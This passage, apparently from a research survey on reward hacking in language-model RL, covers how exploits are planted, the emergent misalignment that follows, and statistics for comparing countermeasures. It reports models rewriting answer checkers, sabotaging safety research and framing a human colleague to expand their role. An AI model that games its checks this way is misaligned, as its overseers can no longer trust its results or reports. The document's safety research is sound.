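MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, planted exploits in two ways that later experiments copied. In the first, they described the exploits in the prompt during reinforcement learning. In the second, called synthetic document fine-tuning, they trained the model on invented texts about the exploits before reinforcement learning and left the hints out of the prompt. Models that learned to hack later sabotaged safety research and cooperated with malicious users in unrelated tests.

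This account comes from later papers, mainly a reproduction from the UK AI Security Institute. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated both methods in March 2026 with open models and competitive programming problems. Their checker had the same three loopholes that Beigi and colleagues used. For the second method, they generated about 70,000 documents, such as fake news articles, research papers and blog posts. After training on these documents, the models mentioned one of the three exploits in 25 to 30% of their answers to general questions about reward hacking, compared with 0 to 7% for the original models. But they hardly ever used the exploits on coding problems unless the prompt encouraged them. The documents raised the baseline rate from zero to something very small, and any further increase had to come from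 reinforcement learning.

Training examples can also introduce an exploit, even by accident. *Countdown-Code* uses an arithmetic game in which a model can edit the file that checks its answer. To fine-tune smaller models, it collected worked solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the check, but o4-mini had cheated in about 190 of these (1.2%).

Of eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned to hack. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on o4-mini's solutions, some of which cheated, before reinforcement learning. After this, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B hacked in over 96% of their final test answers, while Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20% and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. When the researchers repeated the training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without the cheating solutions, hacking stayed near zero, so the examples of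 cheating were responsible rather than the fine-tuning itself.

In a further test, they fixed the number of solutions at 2,000 and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks. Hacking started latest with the 5% set in all three models. Llama-3.2-3B reached a hacking rate of about 80% with each of these sets, even though the 5% set contained only 100 hacks. It had mostly not hacked after the earlier, larger set, which contained about 190. For this model, the share of hacks seems to matter more than their number.

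Fine-tuning a model on planted hacks doesn't always lead to more hacking than skipping fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct hacked in about 60% of its answers after reinforcement learning alone. What appears to be the same model leveled off near 19% when it was first fine-tuned on solutions of which 5% were hacks. The honest 95% may have taught it to solve the puzzle, so it had less to gain by cheating.

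Experimenters can also make discovery more likely without telling the model anything. Golechha and colleagues switched to harder problems, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of the time, so honest solutions earned less reward. For the models trained on documents, they sampled larger groups of rollouts and raised the cap on how much an update can increase an answer's probability, since a low cap mostly holds back rare answers. They also dropped the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Models then learned to hack sooner, but in a few comparisons they also became more misaligned. If that holds up, the penalty affects both factors in the formula.

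### Four models with two seeds each

Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion) on the documents. They then ran reinforcement learning on each model with two seeds and no hints in the prompt. Both Olmo models learned to hack with both seeds, and neither GPT-OSS model did with either seed.

A configuration mistake left the hints in the prompt while training models that had already read the documents, and this time all four models learned to hack. GPT-OSS-120B also found hacks without any planting in the more varied environments of Yudelson and Ivanov, so its failure with documents alone probably depends on the tasks and settings. Two seeds are also very few. The exact interval is 16% to 100% for a model that hacks in both runs and 0% to 84% for one that hacks in neither.

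The researchers then tested whether the models that hacked were also misaligned more broadly. The table shows their overall score for runs without the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

| Model | Hints only | Documents only | Documents and hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | 4.0% | 12.8% (seed 1), 10.0% (seed 2) | 10.1% (seed 1), 14.8% (seed 2) |
| Olmo 32B | 6.4% | 6.3% (seed 1), 5.7% (seed 2) | 5.6% (seed 1) |
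| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.1% | no hacking | 2.3% (seed 2) |

The scores for the two Olmo models trained on documents alone equal the sum of four test results divided by six, so two tests that the researchers dropped apparently still count as zeros. Most of the misalignment in these models comes from one test, in which a model that assists with financial trading can frame a human colleague for breaking the rules in order to expand its own role. With documents alone, Olmo 7B did this in 65% of cases with seed 1 and 39% with seed 2. With documents and hints, the figures were 44% and 71%. If each figure comes from about 100 attempts, the gaps between seeds are nearly four standard errors, so sampling noise in the test is unlikely to explain them. The amount of harm after discovery therefore also varies from run to run, and two runs per model are too few to describe its distribution.

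### When planting changes the harm

In Olmo 7B, the score is two and a half to almost four times as high in runs with documents as in the run with hints only, but in Olmo 32B the method makes hardly any difference. The documents may not be the only reason for the gap in Olmo 7B, because the runs with hints started from a version of the model with different instruction training.

The documents can also cause misalignment before any reinforcement learning. Golechha and colleagues found that training on the documents alone significantly raised the misalignment scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS-120B, but not those of the two smaller models. Without a test before reinforcement learning, some of this misalignment would have looked like a result of hacking. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported no such rise, but Jose and Stastny say that MacDiarmid's team avoided it only by using a particular set of documents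 mixed with 99% ordinary text. Jose and Stastny tried several mixtures, and none reduced the initial misalignment.

One remedy is a control run that trains the same planted model on the same tasks with the loopholes closed. The difference in misalignment between the two runs is a better estimate of the harm from hacking. Golechha and colleagues ran such controls, but the one for Olmo 7B also drifted slightly toward misalignment, which made the increase in that model's highest-scoring run less certain. Even a perfect control can't show whether the documents changed how the model responds to learning a hack.

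Jose and Stastny's experiments suggest that documents do change this. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as an acceptable way to help developers find flaws. The model agreed with this view when questioned, even under pressure. They hoped it would then learn to hack without becoming misaligned, but the runs with documents ended more misaligned than the runs with hints alone. On a misalignment scale from 0 to 1, the four runs with documents ended between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five with hints alone ended between 0.25 and 0.36. Of the 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five, only the actual one gives a difference this large in either direction (p = 0.008). The groups still differed (p = 0.016) without the one test on which the documents had raised misalignment before reinforcement learning.

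In another experiment, they wrote documents claiming that reward hackers prefer consequentialist answers to ethical questions, meaning answers that judge actions by their results. A model that read these documents and then learned to hack gave such answers more often, but learning to hack without the documents had no meaningful effect on the answers. An experimenter who measured only the model that had read the documents might conclude that hacking makes models more consequentialist, even though the documents created the link.

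Inoculation prompting can also affect how much harm hacking causes. In Jose and Stastny's experiments, models trained this way still learned to hack, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that never hacked. The same exploits can lead to very different amounts of harm, depending on how the experimenter introduces them. Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no wider misalignment in models that hacked without a planted exploit. They suggest that planting exploits through documents may prime models to see hacking as part of a malicious character, but they also note that some misalignment appeared in earlier experiments that used hints and no documents.

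Planting may also determine which exploit a model uses. In *Countdown-Code*, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned from examples of o4-mini cheating, then rewrote the checking function in nearly all of its hacks. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which found its hack during reinforcement learning, left that function alone and changed the target number to one it could reach. The examples may not explain the whole difference, because the two models also differ. But if the natural exploit would have been easier to detect or less damaging than the planted one, the planted runs would give a poor estimate of the natural exploit's harm.

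### Extrapolating from the dose

Planting an exploit could also help with the first factor. An experimenter can plant it at several rates, as Lyu and colleagues did, and then extrapolate the trend down to the natural rate.

The hidden words in Prime Intellect's experiments can test this idea, because the company also measured the rare ones. "Forgotten", with a baseline rate of 7.81%, took 11 steps to appear in half of the stories, and "midnight", at 1.56%, took 18. The first rate is five times the second, or 2.32 halvings, so each halving of the baseline rate adds 7/2.32, or about 3 steps. The third column below shows the number of steps this trend predicts for the rarer words.

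| Word | Baseline rate | Straight line | With a wait for 15 rewards | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean | 0.47% | 23 | 36 | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 25 | 49 | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 28 | 87 | over 100 |

The straight line fails because growth doesn't always start right away. A batch of 128 stories contains "forgotten" ten times on average and "midnight" twice, but "ocean" only 0.6 times and "Tuesday" 0.2 times. Most early batches therefore don't contain "Tuesday" and can't reinforce it. Prime Intellect describes this early period as a search phase that takes up most of the time for rare words.

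The wait for a word's first appearance is too short to explain the delay. "Tuesday" should turn up after about five steps, but it was more than 70 steps late. The model probably needs to find a word several times before the word spreads steadily. Suppose a word must first earn 15 rewards at its baseline rate. That takes 1.5 steps for "forgotten", 7.5 for "midnight", 25 for "ocean" and 75 for "Tuesday". Fitting the remaining time to the same two common words gives the fourth column, which is much closer to the observed times. Nobody has measured such a threshold, and 15 is just a number that works fairly well here. The growth formula for GRPO's normalization, which also slows rare behaviors, fits about as well.

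These explanations predict very different onset steps for rarer exploits. For a baseline rate of one in 100,000, the straight line predicts onset near step 50, the GRPO formula near step 840 and the waiting rule near step 11,700. Experiments with common exploits can't show which is right, because all three roughly fit the results for the common words.

Extrapolating the share of runs that hack is just as risky. Suppose that six of ten runs hack at a planted dose, and the natural rate is a hundred times lower. If one find is enough to start a takeover, the planted runs must have averaged −ln(0.4), or 0.92 finds. At the natural rate, the average would be 0.0092, and about 0.9% of runs would hack. If a takeover needs three finds, the average would be 3.1 at the planted dose and 0.031 at the natural rate, and only about five runs in a million would hack naturally. If all ten planted runs hacked,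 the experimenter would learn even less, since any larger number of finds would give the same result.

The calculation also assumes that planting the exploit changes only its baseline rate. But fine-tuning on examples can change how well the model solves the task honestly, and therefore how strongly training reinforces a hack.

### Branching from a checkpoint

Multilevel splitting produces more hacked runs without changing the recipe. *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) traces the approach to the 1950s. It breaks a rare event into a series of stages, each of which is fairly common once the previous one has occurred. For three stages that end in event B₃,

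P(B₃) = P(B₁) × P(B₂ given B₁) × P(B₃ given B₂).

Here is how it could work for training runs with a deadline of 200 steps, using invented numbers.

1. The experimenter starts 20 runs. Four of them sample a rewarded hack before the deadline, and the experimenter saves a checkpoint of each at that step.
2. Five new runs branch off from each of the four checkpoints, with new random numbers. In 6 of these 20 branches, hacks reach 2% of rollouts, and the experimenter saves a checkpoint of each at that point.
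3. Three new runs branch off from each of the six checkpoints. Of these 18 branches, 9 reach onset.

The estimated per-run probability is 4/20 × 6/20 × 9/18, or 3%. The formula in *Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time* (2021) gives the same result by dividing the nine onsets by 20 × 5 × 3 = 300, the number of final branches if every run had passed every stage. The procedure takes 58 runs, 38 of which start partway through training. With 58 complete runs and a 3% chance each, the experimenter would expect fewer than two hacked runs and would see none 17% of the time.

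Each branch has to continue the original run exactly, apart from the random numbers, so the checkpoint must include the optimizer state and the position in the learning-rate schedule as well as the model. The deadline stays at step 200, so a branch that starts at step 150 has only 50 steps left. If the recipe reshuffles its tasks for every run, each branch should also reshuffle the remaining tasks.

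Researchers have used splitting on similar problems. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) estimates how often a self-driving car breaks a traffic rule in simulation. The method discards the drives that stay furthest from a violation, copies the others up to the moment they cross a danger threshold, and simulates the rest of each copied drive again. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) applies splitting to a neural network, but it searches for rare inputs that make an already trained network fail. No published work appears to use splitting to estimate how often reinforcement learning runs end in reward hacking. Beigi and colleagues continued training copies of a single checkpoint, but they did so to compare different rewards.

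The main difficulty is choosing the stages. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) warns that with too few stages, most runs die out before they reach the target, and with too many, the extra work slows the method. If only one run in 10,000 ever samples a rewarded hack, 20 initial runs will almost certainly contain none, and the estimate will be zero. The experimenter would then need an earlier stage that makes the exploit more likely. In the LeetCode experiments, this could be a rise in the share of correct answers that include their own test function. A stage that has little to do with the exploit would waste branches. If some runs can hack without passing through the chosen stage, the estimate will be too low.

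The branches also share a history. In the example, the estimate of the first factor comes from 4 of 20 runs, with an exact interval of 6% to 44%, and adding branches at later stages can't narrow it. All nine onsets might descend from one unusual checkpoint. Splitting gives the right answer on average over many repetitions, but a single estimate can be far off, so an experimenter should repeat the whole procedure or at least report how many of the original runs have descendants that hacked.

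### Forecasting over queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate to rare events in a different way. They want to know whether a finished model will misbehave in response to any of, say, 100,000 queries, after a test with far fewer. For each test query, they estimate the probability p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behavior, which can be above zero even if every sampled answer looks harmless. They convert p into a score,

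ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, with the score on one axis and the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it on the other. Extending the line gives the score to expect from the riskiest query in a larger set.

For example, suppose the riskiest 1% of queries have a p of at least 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest 0.1% have a p of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the straight line holds, it shrinks by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold, to 2.7 and then to 1.8. The riskiest query in 100,000 should then have a p of about 1.7%.

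In tests with requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances, 86% of the forecasts for 90,000 queries based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test size and forecast size, the figure was 72%. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. Jones and colleagues caution that the forecasts depend heavily on which ten queries happen to be the riskiest in the test. The method also assumes that later queries resemble the test queries.

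All of these queries go to one fixed model, so the forecast doesn't cover what would happen if the developer trained the model again. Applying the method to runs would require a score for how close each clean run came to hacking, such as its highest share of hacks, and a smooth trend from the clean runs to the hacked ones. But runs tend to split into those that take off and those that don't. If 100 runs peak between 0.1% and 0.5% hacks, a line through the ten highest would probably predict a peak of a few percent in the worst of 10,000 runs, even if some of those runs would take off and reach 90%. At 49 A100 hours per run, the estimate by Deng and colleagues, the 100 runs would take about 4,900 hours.

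The method might be more useful for estimating discovery, because the initial model is also fixed and each training task has its own probability of producing the exploit. An experimenter could use a small sample of tasks to forecast how likely the exploit is on the riskiest tasks in a large training set. That would help them estimate how many hacks will appear in the first training steps.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that could help measure the individual probabilities. Like EleutherAI, Yang and colleagues use importance sampling, but they sample from a copy of the model whose weights they changed to make the rare behavior more common. They tested this on more than 300 kinds of events with probabilities as low as one in a billion. The method is a form of planting with an exact correction, but it works on single answers.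 A whole training run would need the product of the corrections for all its rollouts. Even if each of 51,200 corrections randomly raised or lowered the product by only about 1%, the product would typically vary by a factor of ten from run to run, and a few runs would dominate the average.

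## Comparing two recipes when outcomes differ by run

Experimenters often care more about whether a countermeasure makes a recipe less likely to lead to hacking than about the exact probability. They run the recipe a few times with the countermeasure and a few times without, then compare how many runs hack. Suppose all three runs without it hack and none of the three runs with it do. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split this uneven, in either direction, if the countermeasure does nothing. The three hacked runs would then be equally likely to be any three of the six, and there are 20 ways to choose them. Two of these put all three in the same group, so the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10.

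| First recipe | Second recipe | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 hacked | 0 of 3 hacked | 0.10 |
| 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.03 |
| 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.008 |
| 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.09 |
| 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.01 |

The last two rows are real LeetCode counts. Screening with exact labels (4 of 10) clearly reduced hacking compared with no monitor. The count alone is weaker evidence that easier problems (6 of 10) also reduced it.

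With three runs per recipe, no result can reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05, but the result can still be useful evidence. If all three runs of the first recipe hack and none of the second do, independent uniform priors on each recipe's probability of hacking give a 98.6% chance that the second recipe is less likely to hack. Those priors treat large differences as plausible from the start, so a reader who thinks most countermeasures do nothing should be less confident.

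### How many runs a comparison needs

Let p₁ and p₂ be the two recipes' probabilities of hacking and p̄ their average. By the normal approximation, an 80% chance of getting a p-value below 0.05 requires about

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs of each recipe. Telling 80% from 20% takes about 10 runs per recipe, and telling 50% from 20% takes about 39. Fisher's test is stricter than the approximation and would detect the first difference only 64% of the time with 10 runs each. A standard correction raises the numbers to about 13 and 45. At 49 A100 hours per run, 45 runs of each recipe would take about 4,400 hours.

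Comparing continuous scores can take just as many runs. In *What Broke & Why*, a practical book on reinforcement learning for language models, Verma (2026) considers scores with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between seeds. Detecting a 5-point gain then takes about 16 runs per recipe, and detecting a 2-point gain takes 99. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) explain such calculations in *How Many Random Seeds?* and warn that the calculated error rates can be wrong when scores violate a test's assumptions.

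### Three models tested on 113 problems

*Steering RL Training* reports differences significant at the 0.01 level with only three runs per recipe. This is possible because its paired t-test uses the 113 test problems as its sample, rather than the runs. For each problem, the test compares the average score of the three models trained with one recipe to the average score of the three trained with the other.

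The paired test can show a significant difference between two recipes that are equally likely to produce hacking. Suppose each run of either recipe has a one-in-three chance of hacking, and in three runs of each, one of the first recipe's runs hacks and none of the second's do. If the hacked model hacks on 45% of problems, the average hack rates are 15% and 0%. The paired test gives a t-value of at least 9.6, far above the 2.6 needed for significance at 0.01, while Fisher's test on the runs gives p = 1. Two such recipes would produce different numbers of hacked runs in 66% of experiments, and nearly all of those differences would be significant under the paired test.

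The test does support the narrower conclusion that these trained models would also differ on other problems of the same kind. Pairing the scores by problem is sensible too, since it removes differences in difficulty. This is the right comparison for someone choosing which of the trained models to use.

*Steering RL Training* also reports the number of hacked runs for each countermeasure and warns that a single run would often have led to the wrong conclusion. To compare coding performance under screening and penalties, it treats each run as one data point and finds screening 2.3 percentage points better, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 4.3. Its claim that penalties prevent hacking better is less certain. Only 1 of 15 penalty runs ended above 20% hacking, against 4 of 15 screening runs, but Fisher's test gives p = 0.33 if we ignore the differences between monitors. Surprisingly, models trained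 with exact labels also solved more problems than models trained without the loophole. That comparison used the test over problems, so new runs could change the result.

*The MultiBERTs* describes a method that accounts for uncertainty from both training seeds and test examples. The method repeatedly draws random sets of each, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference between two recipes to see how much it varies. In a comparison of two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT, with 25 models each, resampling only the seeds gave p = 0.005, resampling only the test examples gave 0.053, and resampling both gave 0.132. The method can't make up for missing runs. If all three runs of a recipe are clean, every resampled set is also clean, so the calculation leaves out the uncertainty about a fourth run.

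### Getting more from a fixed budget

Recording when each run starts hacking takes no extra training. Suppose that five runs without a countermeasure start hacking at steps 60, 70, 80, 90 and 110, and five runs with it start at steps 100, 120, 140, 150 and 170. All ten runs hack, so Fisher's test gives p = 1, but a rank test on the onset times gives p = 0.016. If some runs end before hacking starts, a log-rank test can compare the survival curves instead. Both recipes need the same rule for defining onset and equally frequent evaluations. The comparison is useful only if a delay is valuable in itself, because a countermeasure that delays hacking may not prevent it. With three runs per recipe, a rank test, like Fisher's test, can't give a p-value below 0.10.

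Smaller models allow more runs with the same compute. By Deng and colleagues' figures, 490 A100 hours are enough for ten runs of Qwen3-4B or about 37 of Qwen3-0.6B. The extra runs help only if the countermeasure affects both models in the same way, which is not certain. In Wu and Tang's experiments, easier problems kept Phi-4-mini from returning to hacking but did not stop Llama-3.2-3B. An experimenter could use small models to choose between countermeasures, then check the best one with a few runs of the large model.

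Using the same task orders and seeds for both recipes can also help, because luck that affects both runs in a pair cancels out of the difference. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the variance of the average difference over n pairs as

(σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀)/n,

where σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of the two recipes' results and ρ is the correlation between paired runs. If the standard deviations are equal and ρ is 0.5, pairing is worth as much as doubling the number of runs. If ρ is zero it gains nothing, and if ρ is negative it makes the estimate worse. In Sharma's test, an economic simulation with 22 shared seeds, the correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99.

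*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) also recommends shared seeds, but how the two recipes' results correlate across those seeds may depend on the metric. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares GRPO with a variant on math problems, using the same three seeds for both. The correlation between the two methods' results is 0.97 for the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, but almost exactly −1 for success on the first attempt. Three pairs of runs are too few to estimate either correlation reliably.

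For reward hacking, a shared task order is probably more useful than shared sampling numbers, because the order stays the same throughout training, while shared sampling numbers lose their effect once the countermeasure changes the model's answers. The experimenter should still use several orders, or the result may apply only to one. Pairing can also weaken the evidence when outcomes are yes-or-no. If the first run hacks and the second does not in all three pairs, a paired sign test gives p = 0.25, while Fisher's test on the same six runs gives p = 0.10.

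An experimenter can also start with a few runs of each recipe and add more only where the results look close. This has to be planned in advance, because every extra test is another chance for a false positive. With normally distributed scores, testing at the 0.05 level after each of five equal batches finds a difference between identical recipes about 14% of the time. *AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that corrects for this while adding runs in batches until it finds a difference or reaches a preset maximum. Five runs each were enough to separate two algorithms on one simulated robot, but on another the test still found no difference between the same algorithms after 30 runs each. With few runs, the test's guarantee covers only whether the two sets of scores have the same distribution, not whether their averages differ. The test also requires each recipe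 to stay exactly the same across batches.

### Averages and error bars that match no run

In the earlier example of recipe B, three of ten models always hack and seven never do. The average is 30% and the standard deviation is 48 percentage points, so the usual error bar of one standard deviation runs from −18% to 78%. That range includes negative rates, which are impossible, and leaves out all three hacking models. A bar of one standard error, from 15% to 45%, contains none of the ten models. It would also shrink with more runs, even though the models would differ just as much.

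Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found similar problems in control tasks. They trained two algorithms on 59 tasks, with 100 runs for each combination. Only about 32% of the score distributions were compatible with a normal distribution. In one task, 30% of runs failed, but their scores fell outside the range of one standard deviation around the average. The paper recommends reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile and highlighting individual learning curves. With three runs, showing all of them is simpler.

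Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) gave the best-known advice for comparisons with few runs in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew small samples from those runs to see how much published scores could change by chance. They recommend reporting intervals instead of single numbers, and calculating them by resampling runs within each game. Pooling results across games makes a handful of runs per game more informative, but a study of one loophole has no set of tasks to pool. Even with 26 games, they found that the intervals were too narrow with three runs per game.

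They also recommend performance profiles, which plot the share of runs that score above each level and work well for reward hacking. For recipe A, where every model hacks on 30% of tasks, the curve stays at 100% of models up to a hacking rate of 30%, then drops to zero. For recipe B, where 30% of models hack on every task and the rest never hack, the curve stays at 30% of models up to a hacking rate of 100%.

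Their preferred average, the interquartile mean, is riskier here. It drops the highest and lowest quarter of scores and averages the rest, so a few extreme results have little influence. If 5 of 20 runs hack on every task and the others never hack, the interquartile mean is 0%. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the same objection, using agents that learned to jump off a cliff in every game, and adds that the measure was meant for combining very different games. In another of its examples, about 5% of runs fail badly, so a set of ten runs has about a 60% chance of including none of these failures. It says five runs are almost always too few to support strong claims.

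Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting the size of a difference with an interval, rather than dividing results into significant and nonsignificant ones. In the LeetCode experiment with ten runs each, screening reduced the share of hacked runs by 60 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval from 20 to 83. The interval is more useful than p = 0.01 because it shows that the benefit could be modest or very large.

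### What a paper should report

Later work on language models gives similar advice. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* recommends measuring the variation between seeds before testing changes to a recipe. Its three seeds differed by up to 7.7 percentage points in accuracy, though that figure may not apply to other models. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports its runs clearly. It lists results for each seed, marks a run that did not take place, and explains that some runs share an initial model, so the differences between them don't reflect the variation of the full training process.

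For reward hacking, a paper should include:

- The outcome of every run, including its final hacking rate and its onset step if it has one.
- The rule for onset, with its threshold and the number of steps between evaluations.
- The planned and actual length of each run, and the reason if it stopped early.
- What the seed controlled, such as task order, sampling or new weights, and what the runs shared.
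- The number of runs the researchers discarded, with their results and the reasons.
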